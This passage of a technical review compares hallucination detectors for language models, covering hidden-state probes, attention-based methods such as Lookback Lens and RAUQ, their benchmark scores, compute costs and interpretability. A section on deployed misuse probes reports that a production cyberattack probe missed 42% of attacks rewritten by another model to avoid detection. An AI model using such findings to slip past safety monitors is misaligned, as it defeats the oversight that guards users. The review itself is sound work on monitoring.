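Sheeps, a hidden-state detector from 2024, uses this kind of pooling. Vazhentsev and colleagues included it in a test on ten datasets covering summaries, translation, general knowledge, questions about a passage and mathematics. They had developed neither Sheeps nor Lookback Lens, so they had little reason to favour either.

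The performance measure was the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which shows how much the remaining answers improve as a user discards those the detector rates least reliable, up to half of the total. A PRR of 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is perfect. Suppose the remaining answers average 60% correct when the user discards at random and 80% when the worst ones go first. A detector that achieves 70% then has a PRR of (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5.

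In one version of the test, the detectors were trained on the same dataset they were tested on, and in the other, on the nine remaining datasets. The table leaves out Factoscope, the weakest trained detector.

| Detector | Input | Same dataset | Other nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| Sheeps | Hidden states | 0.511 | 0.221 |
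| SATRMD+MSP | Hidden states and probabilities | 0.487 | 0.279 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| TAD | Attention and probabilities | 0.538 | 0.220 |
| RAUQ | Attention and probabilities, no training | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities, no training | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Sheeps scored slightly higher than Lookback Lens in both columns and beat it on seven of the ten datasets in each. SAPLMA, the oldest of the hidden-state detectors, scored much lower than both. Much of attention's apparent advantage in a study can therefore depend on which hidden-state detector serves as the baseline.

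TAD had the best average when the training data matched the test data. Some of the same researchers developed it, and it uses token probabilities as well as attention, so its lead over Sheeps does not show that attention alone is better.

In the right-hand column, all the trained detectors scored below perplexity, which uses only the average log probability of the tokens. RAUQ scored higher than perplexity, but it does not learn from labelled errors, so a change of dataset does not put it at the same disadvantage as the trained detectors. Its score on news summaries is also uncertain, as it is 0.45 in this comparison but 0.16 and 0.19 in two other tests in the same paper. With 0.16, RAUQ's average would be about 0.40, only just above perplexity.

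### Factual and contextual errors

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that attention helps most with contextual hallucinations. They tested factual errors with HaluEval questions and contextual errors with news summaries. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Feature | Factual errors | Contextual hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Last hidden state | 76 | 74 |
| Llama-2-7B | Lookback ratio | 75 | 83 |
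| Vicuna-7B | Last hidden state | 76 | 78 |
| Vicuna-7B | Lookback ratio | 82 | 87 |

In both models, attention's advantage was larger for contextual hallucinations. A third feature, sharpness, which measures how widely each head spreads its attention, was only 60% to 66% accurate.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Truth directions are often clearer in the middle of a network than in its last layer, so hidden states from a middle layer might have done better. The lookback ratio is also defined differently here, as the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens rather than to itself. This measure does not separate attention to the document from attention to the model's own text.

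Vazhentsev and colleagues' results can be split in a similar way. The contextual group below contains three sets of summaries and one set of questions about a passage. The factual group contains TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, MMLU and SciQ (science questions). The scores are average PRR.

| Detector | Same dataset, contextual | Same dataset, factual | Other datasets, contextual | Other datasets, factual |
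|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeps | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

When the training data matched the test data, the hidden-state detector did slightly better on contextual hallucinations, where we would expect the attention-based detector to do better. When the training data came from other datasets, Lookback Lens did slightly better on contextual hallucinations, and Sheeps did better by a larger margin on factual errors. These results fit the expected pattern, but both detectors' scores on contextual hallucinations were close to chance.

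Attention-based detectors can also transfer badly between sets of factual questions. Binkowski and colleagues trained LapEigvals on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.889 on new TriviaQA questions and 0.818 on Natural Questions, but only 0.522 on TruthfulQA. When it was trained on TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.631. Like some truth probes, LapEigvals may have learned features specific to TruthfulQA, though the benchmark's small size could also explain the low scores. The study compared LapEigvals mainly with other attention features, so these results do not show whether it detects errors better than methods that use hidden states.

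### Using a detector to choose the text

Chuang and colleagues also compared the two signals as guides for choosing between continuations. They trained each classifier on 1,000 news summaries and tested it on three tasks:

- **XSum:** one-sentence summaries of news articles, scored by the percentage that GPT-4o judged correct.
- **Natural Questions:** questions about supplied documents, scored by the percentage of correct answers.
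- **MT-Bench:** 50 conversations, in which GPT-4o rated from 1 to 10 how faithful the second reply was to the earlier text.

| Method | XSum (%) | Natural Questions (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 49.0 | 71.2 | 6.08 |
| Hidden states, best layer on each test | 48.9 | 73.9 | 5.71 |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6 | 74.2 | 6.27 |
| Separate entailment model | 59.0 | 74.2 | 6.12 |

The entailment model uses only the text to predict whether the document supports the output. It was trained on about 731,000 labelled examples, but Lookback Lens almost matched it with only 1,000.

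Attention's advantage in these comparisons is clearest on XSum. The classifiers had also trained on summaries, so a change of task cannot explain why hidden states failed. Attention kept its advantage at other continuation lengths. With 16 tokens at a time, Lookback Lens reached 57.7% and the best hidden-state layer reached 51.2%. On Natural Questions, the two signals were almost equally useful.

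The hidden-state probe may have helped a little more on XSum than the table suggests. Without a classifier, the model always wrote its most probable next token, whereas the probe chose among eight randomly sampled continuations, and random sampling often produces more errors. A probe that only matches the unguided model may therefore be choosing better continuations than a random pick would. Picking one of the eight at random would have been a useful control. Each score also comes from a single run.

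### Combining the signals

If attention and hidden states capture different information, a detector that uses both should do better than one that uses either alone. In Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues combined all their features and reached 87% accuracy on factual errors, compared with 76% for the best single feature. On contextual hallucinations, the combination reached 85%, compared with 83%.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from combining the features. The 87% and 85% are for four-token windows, the best of several options. With eight-token windows, the same features gave 82% and 83%, so on contextual hallucinations the combination was no better than the lookback ratio alone. When the detector used only the last token, accuracy fell to about 52%. A fairer test would keep the window fixed and add one feature at a time.

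There is better evidence for combining attention with token probabilities. With α set to 1, RAUQ ignores attention and is equivalent to perplexity. Adding attention raised the average PRR across the ten datasets from 0.385 to 0.432. LEMON also gained a little from using both signals.

### Moving a detector to another model

Chuang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy Lookback Lens loses when it moves from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model to the 13-billion-parameter one, using a regression to translate lookback ratios between the two. The table shows AUROC on marked spans for the transferred detector and for one trained directly on the larger model.

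| Training → test | Trained on 13B | Trained on 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers → answers | 0.933 | 0.806 |
| Answers → summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 |
| Summaries → answers | 0.843 | 0.782 |

The detector remained useful when transferred from the smaller model to the larger one, but its score fell by 0.06 to 0.13. On windows the score fell by less than 0.02, though even a detector trained on the larger model scored only 0.60 to 0.64 there. When the transferred detector chose between continuations, the share of correct XSum summaries rose by 3.2 points from 52.9%, a third of the gain in the smaller model. A detector trained on summaries did not noticeably improve the larger model's answers to questions.

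These two models belong to the same family, which probably makes transfer easier than it was for LEMON, whose tests included other families.

None of this shows that attention transfers between models better than hidden states do. Chuang and colleagues translated only lookback ratios, but the same kind of regression could translate the larger model's 5,120-entry hidden states into the smaller model's 4,096-entry ones.

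## How do the two signals compare in cost and in what they explain?

Accuracy gives little reason to prefer either signal, so the choice may depend on how much computing each one needs and what a user can learn from an alarm. Hidden states take less computing to collect, because the fastest software for running models never stores attention weights. But attention weights are easier to relate to particular words in the text.

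### The arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model

A model the size of Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and hidden states of 4,096 entries. Processing one token takes about 6.6 billion multiplications, one for almost every weight in the model. Attention adds 8,192 multiplications per layer for each earlier token, half to compute the attention weights and half to mix the value vectors. With 4,000 earlier tokens, this comes to about another billion.

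A linear probe on one layer needs only 4,096 multiplications per token. An attention-pooled probe needs about twice as many, because it computes a relevance score as well as an error score.

The number of attention weights grows with the length of the text. The model has 1,024 heads, and each computes one weight per earlier token, so a new token after 4,000 others has about 4.1 million weights. Lookback Lens reduces these to 1,024 ratios, mostly by addition. Its classifier then needs only 1,024 multiplications, fewer than a linear probe, and nearly all of the computation goes into obtaining and adding up the weights.

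TruthX does much more work. Each of its encoders reduces 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and then to 1,024, which takes

4,096 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 1,024 ≈ 10.5 million

multiplications. The decoder needs the same number to reverse these steps. An edit runs both encoders once and the decoder twice, for a total of about 42 million, and ten edited modules need about 420 million. The table compares these costs with the 6.6 billion multiplications of the model itself.

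| Method | Extra multiplications per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, stored as a bias | 0 | 0% |
| Lookback Lens, given the attention weights | 1,024 | 0.00002% |
| Linear probe | 4,096 | 0.00006% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 8,192 | 0.0001% |
| SAPLMA | 1.1 million | 0.02% |
| TruthX, ten modules | 420 million | 6% |

The TruthX figure leaves out the small attention step that combines the two encoded vectors. Editing all 64 modules instead of ten would raise the added computation from about 6% to about 41%. The ten edits have to run one after another, because each changes the input to later modules, so they could increase running time by more than 6%. Zhang and colleagues offer a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with TruthX "baked-in", but the download presumably still includes the editor, because the edit varies by token.

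### Why fast attention software does not return the weights

A simple attention program writes all the attention weights to the graphics processor's main memory, then reads them back to mix the value vectors. For long texts, moving the weights can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention and similar programs, called kernels, avoid these transfers by processing the earlier tokens in small blocks and keeping only running totals in the chip's fast memory.

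Suppose a head attends to three tokens. It gives them raw scores, and after exponentiation these are 2, 1 and 1. To keep the example short, let each value vector be a single number: 10, 4 and 6. The first block contains the first two tokens, so the running total of the exponentials is 3 and the running weighted sum is 2 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 24. The third token raises these to 4 and 30, and the head's output is 30/4 = 7.5. The attention weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the kernel never needs to calculate them. It does not know the final total, 4, until the last block, and by then it has discarded the separate exponentials. (Real kernels also rescale the totals to keep the numbers from becoming too large.)

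For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the hidden states of one layer take up about a thousandth as much memory as a complete set of attention tables. The set has 1,024 tables of 4,000 × 4,000 entries, or about 16 billion entries in total. At two bytes each, these would take up 33 gigabytes, compared with about 13 for the model itself. The hidden states take up 33 megabytes.

A detector that needs attention weights has several ways around this:

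- Use the fast kernel for the prompt and a slower one while the model writes. This is enough for Lookback Lens, which needs only the weights of new tokens.
- Recompute the weights separately for the heads that matter. Each weight takes 128 multiplications, so all 1,024 heads would need about 520 million per new token after 4,000 tokens, somewhat more than TruthX. Ten heads, the most that TOHA uses, would need only 5 million.
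- Run the finished text through the model again with a slower kernel. This repeats nearly all the arithmetic, though it takes less time than writing the text did, because the model can process all the tokens together.
- Rewrite the fast kernel to return a summary. In the example above, if the first two tokens were the document, a separate running total for them would be 3, and dividing by 4 gives the document's share of attention, 0.75. The lookback ratio needs little more than this.

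The last option would probably add the least overhead, but someone has to write and maintain the kernel for each type of hardware. A linear probe needs only a copy of a vector the model has already computed.

### Measured delays

The number of multiplications predicts running time poorly. When a model writes for one user, the processor spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so a little extra arithmetic may cause no delay, while extra memory transfers may cause more delay than the multiplication count suggests.

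The available measurements come from different models and machines. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured how long it takes to copy the hidden states from one layer of a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters. With one input at a time, a forward pass took about 26 milliseconds, and copying added no measurable delay. With eight inputs at a time, copying added 0.067%. These figures exclude running the probe, but the table above suggests that a linear probe would add very little.

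Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured how much LEMON, their attention-based detector, slows down Llama-2-13B. Its two versions increased the time to generate each token by 6% and 8%. The faster version added 2.6 milliseconds, of which the detector's network took 0.3. Switching to a slower attention kernel, extracting the weights and updating the graph of tokens took the rest. They timed only one text, and the overhead would probably be higher for a longer one because it has more attention weights per token.

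RAUQ has a much lower measured overhead. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that it added 0.3% to an average response time of 1.16 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B on an Nvidia H100. RAUQ uses only each head's attention to the preceding token, and only in the middle layers, so it needs about 400 attention weights per new token however long the text is. But if the model was already running with a slower kernel before they added RAUQ, the 0.3% leaves out the time added by switching to that kernel.

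All of these methods take far less computation than sampling several answers and comparing them. In the same test, five sampling-based detectors increased the response time by 425% to 820%. Running a separate model as a checker is also slower. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with separate models that screen prompts before the main model answers. A fairly elaborate probe was more than twice as fast as even the smallest separate model, which has 780 million parameters, and used 1 gigabyte less memory.

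Lookback Lens takes little compute as a detector, but Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that using it to choose among candidate continuations takes more time. With eight candidates at every step, the model generates eight times as many tokens as it keeps. A hidden-state probe used in the same way would require the same extra generation.

Checking for likely errors before the model writes anything may save the most computation. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained attention-pooled probes on the hidden states of the question alone, using five models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Compared with the best detector that also used the answer, the probes' AUROC was on average 4% lower on SQuAD, a set of short factual questions, and 7% lower on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining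 several facts. If the probe flags a question, the user can look up a source or switch to a stronger model instead of generating an answer that is likely to be wrong. Middle layers gave the clearest signal, so the check could run before the model has finished processing the question.

### Labels and access

The editing methods seem to need the fewest labels, although inference-time intervention uses several labels per question. Each TruthfulQA question has about seven labelled answers, so 40 questions supply nearly 300.

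| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| TruthX | About 40 questions, with 80 answers |
| Inference-time intervention | About 40 questions, with nearly 300 answers |
| TOHA | 50 to 100 answers, or none in one version |
| Lookback Lens | 1,000 to 2,000 examples |
| SAPLMA | About 5,000 sentences |
| LEMON | None from the monitored model, but labelled text from others |
| RAUQ and perplexity | None |

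These numbers depend more on the task than on the signal. The editing methods mainly need two averages, which stabilize quickly as examples are added. Li and colleagues found that the truth direction in their best head changed little after fairly few questions. A classifier usually needs more examples because it must fit a separate weight for each input.

Labeling also takes more work for detectors than for editing methods. Editing methods can use answers that someone has already written and marked, but a detector works best with labels on the model's own errors, which people or a stronger model must find. Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes require even more labeling, because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong, so 1,000 questions require generating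 and checking 10,000 answers.

Both signals require access to the model's internals. People who use a model through a company's website or API usually see only text and sometimes token probabilities, which are enough to compute perplexity but not to run a truth probe or Lookback Lens. The company itself can use any of these methods. Models return attention weights in different formats, so Vazhentsev and colleagues had to convert each model's output into a common one. Editing requires permission to change hidden states as well as read them.

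### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both reported running hidden-state probes on real traffic. These probes are designed to detect misuse rather than false statements, so the reports are evidence about cost and engineering, not about detecting truth.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes, tested on Gemini 2.5 Flash, that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each prompt. The chosen probe had a weighted error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the prompts and 3.71% when the smaller Flash-Lite did. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily.

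When the probe and the language model are combined, the probe classifies the clear cases, and the language model checks only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two cutoffs. With about 8% of prompts going to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

Long prompts caused the most trouble. Kramár and colleagues trained some probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

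| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | False alarms on long prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention-pooled | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Averaging token scores fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the overall average is −0.94, but the highest ten-token window averages 5. A truth probe that averages over a long report could likewise miss a single false sentence. Training on long prompts also helped, but it cost 22 times as much. The chosen probe, which uses ten-token windows, still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

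*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Anthropic's system for detecting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every conversation, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model, checks the suspicious ones. The system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a "shadow deployment", which usually means that it scores real traffic without affecting the replies. It needed less than a fortieth of the computation of the earlier design, in which a language model checked every conversation. The probes also seemed to pick up signals that the separate classifier missed.

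A truth probe could fill the same role by passing doubtful answers to a slower fact-checker, but labelling would be harder. A security expert can usually tell from the text whether a prompt asks for a working attack, while someone labelling a claim about an obscure bridge has to look it up. False answers are also much more common than cyberattacks, so the slower checker would have more answers to check.

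### What a user can learn from an alarm

Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. The year is right, but she was born in Warsaw. A truth probe on the final token might give the sentence a low score without showing whether the place or the year is wrong. Scoring every token may help locate the error, as it did with the word "languages" in one of TruthX's examples. But later tokens can score low too, because their hidden states include information about the earlier mistake, and the scores don't provide the correct birthplace.

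Attention weights give more detail than hidden-state probes. If a model wrote "Paris" while summarising a biography, a user could see which heads attended to which words of the biography at that point. Chuang and colleagues chose attention partly because they consider it a measure people can understand.

The detector loses much of this detail. The lookback ratio adds up a head's attention over the whole document, so the ratio is the same whether the head attends to the sentence about Curie's birth or, equally strongly, to one about her death. The user has to go back to the individual attention weights to find the source of a claim.

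The classifier's weights show how much each head contributed to a score, but the information is spread over many heads, so a full explanation of why an output was flagged would have to list many small contributions. When Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on answers and tested it on summaries, the ten heads with the largest weights reached an AUROC of only 0.71, compared with 0.85 for all 1,024. No group of four layers did as well as the full set either, though the middle layers came closest.

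RAUQ comes closer to a readable explanation because it uses one head per layer. In the example about Henry VIII's portrait, a user can see that head's attention drop at the word "falcon". Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that mostly the same heads were useful across tasks. But the detector seems to depend on low attention, whether or not it has just fallen. They tested three variants that compare a head's attention with its recent level, and none was consistently better than the attention weight itself.

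A different advantage of a truth direction is that researchers can add it to the hidden states and see whether the answer changes, which has worked well in some simple tasks. This tests whether the direction affects the output but does not show how. Li and colleagues say they do not claim to understand how their shift changes the model's representations.

### Do attention weights explain an output?

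*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, an older design than transformers, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the prediction changed when the researchers removed a word. Jain and Wallace could also replace the weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. They argued that if two conflicting sets of weights lead to the same prediction, neither can be treated as the reason for it.

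*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each input and left the rest of the network unchanged, so perhaps no trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. They then gave the weights to a simpler network that could not compute its own. The original weights helped it more than the alternative ones did, so they contained information about the task. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what the explanation is for, because a plausible account can be useful even if it is not the only possible one.

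Both sides can be right because a head's output is a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and both tokens have the value vector (2, 1). The output is (2, 1), and it stays the same if we swap the weights. If the second value vector were (0, 5), swapping the weights would change the output from (1.8, 1.4) to (0.2, 4.6). We can therefore learn little about an output from attention weights unless we also know the value vectors.

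Attention maps are also hard to interpret because, by a transformer's middle layers, a token's hidden state contains information from many earlier tokens. Marks and Tegmark found that information about a whole statement can gather at its full stop. A head that attends to that full stop may be retrieving the statement, even though its attention map would seem to show only punctuation. A head may also attend to the word "Warsaw" and retrieve only the fact that Warsaw is a city.

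Attention can still work as a detector. Lookback Lens needs its ratios to differ between supported and unsupported text, which they can do without showing why the model wrote a particular word. The objection applies when a user treats the most attended sentence as the source of a claim. A direct test would block the head's attention to that sentence and check whether the model still makes the claim. Steering provides the same kind of evidence for a truth direction.

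An experiment by Vazhentsev and colleagues suggests that attention weights may not be essential even for attention-based detection. They replaced the weights in RAUQ with integrated gradients, which estimate each input's contribution by measuring how sensitive the output is to that input as it changes from a neutral starting value to its real one. The detector's score fell by only 0.4% on average. RAUQ may therefore be measuring a more general dependence on recent text, which attention weights can estimate with little computation.

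### What TruthX's encoders make harder to see

A linear probe is a single list of weights, so researchers can compute exactly how a change in the hidden state will affect its score. They can also compare its direction with others, such as those for tone or refusing to answer. TruthX's edit differs from token to token, so there is no single vector to compare.

The encoders can also find patterns that no direction captures. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so the mass-mean direction is zero, and no linear probe can classify all four points correctly. Two ReLU units are enough to separate them:

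score = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

This gives 2 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. An editor with such units could move a false statement to the most suitable true point, which a fixed direction cannot do. But here the encoder computes the true–false axis from the hidden state. The language model might compute the same pattern in a later layer or never use it.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the semantic and truthful spaces in two dimensions, using validation examples. True and false examples overlapped in the semantic space but formed separate groups in the truthful space. The plots show that the separation holds for new questions from the same benchmark. They can't show what distinguishes the groups, because the training loss rewards any feature that separates true answers from false ones, including tone.

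Researchers could recover some of the lost detail by computing which changes to a given token's hidden state would most affect its position in the truthful space. This is possible because a ReLU network behaves like a linear one as long as the same units stay active. Researchers could also try replacing the encoders with the average edit for each module. If that worked as well, it would remove the 6% of extra computation and leave ten directions to study.

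Complex attention-based detectors are also hard to inspect. LEMON passes the attention weights through a neural network with several layers, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues leave to future work the question of which heads and layers matter. A logistic regression on lookback ratios is easier to inspect than LEMON, just as a linear probe is easier to inspect than TruthX.
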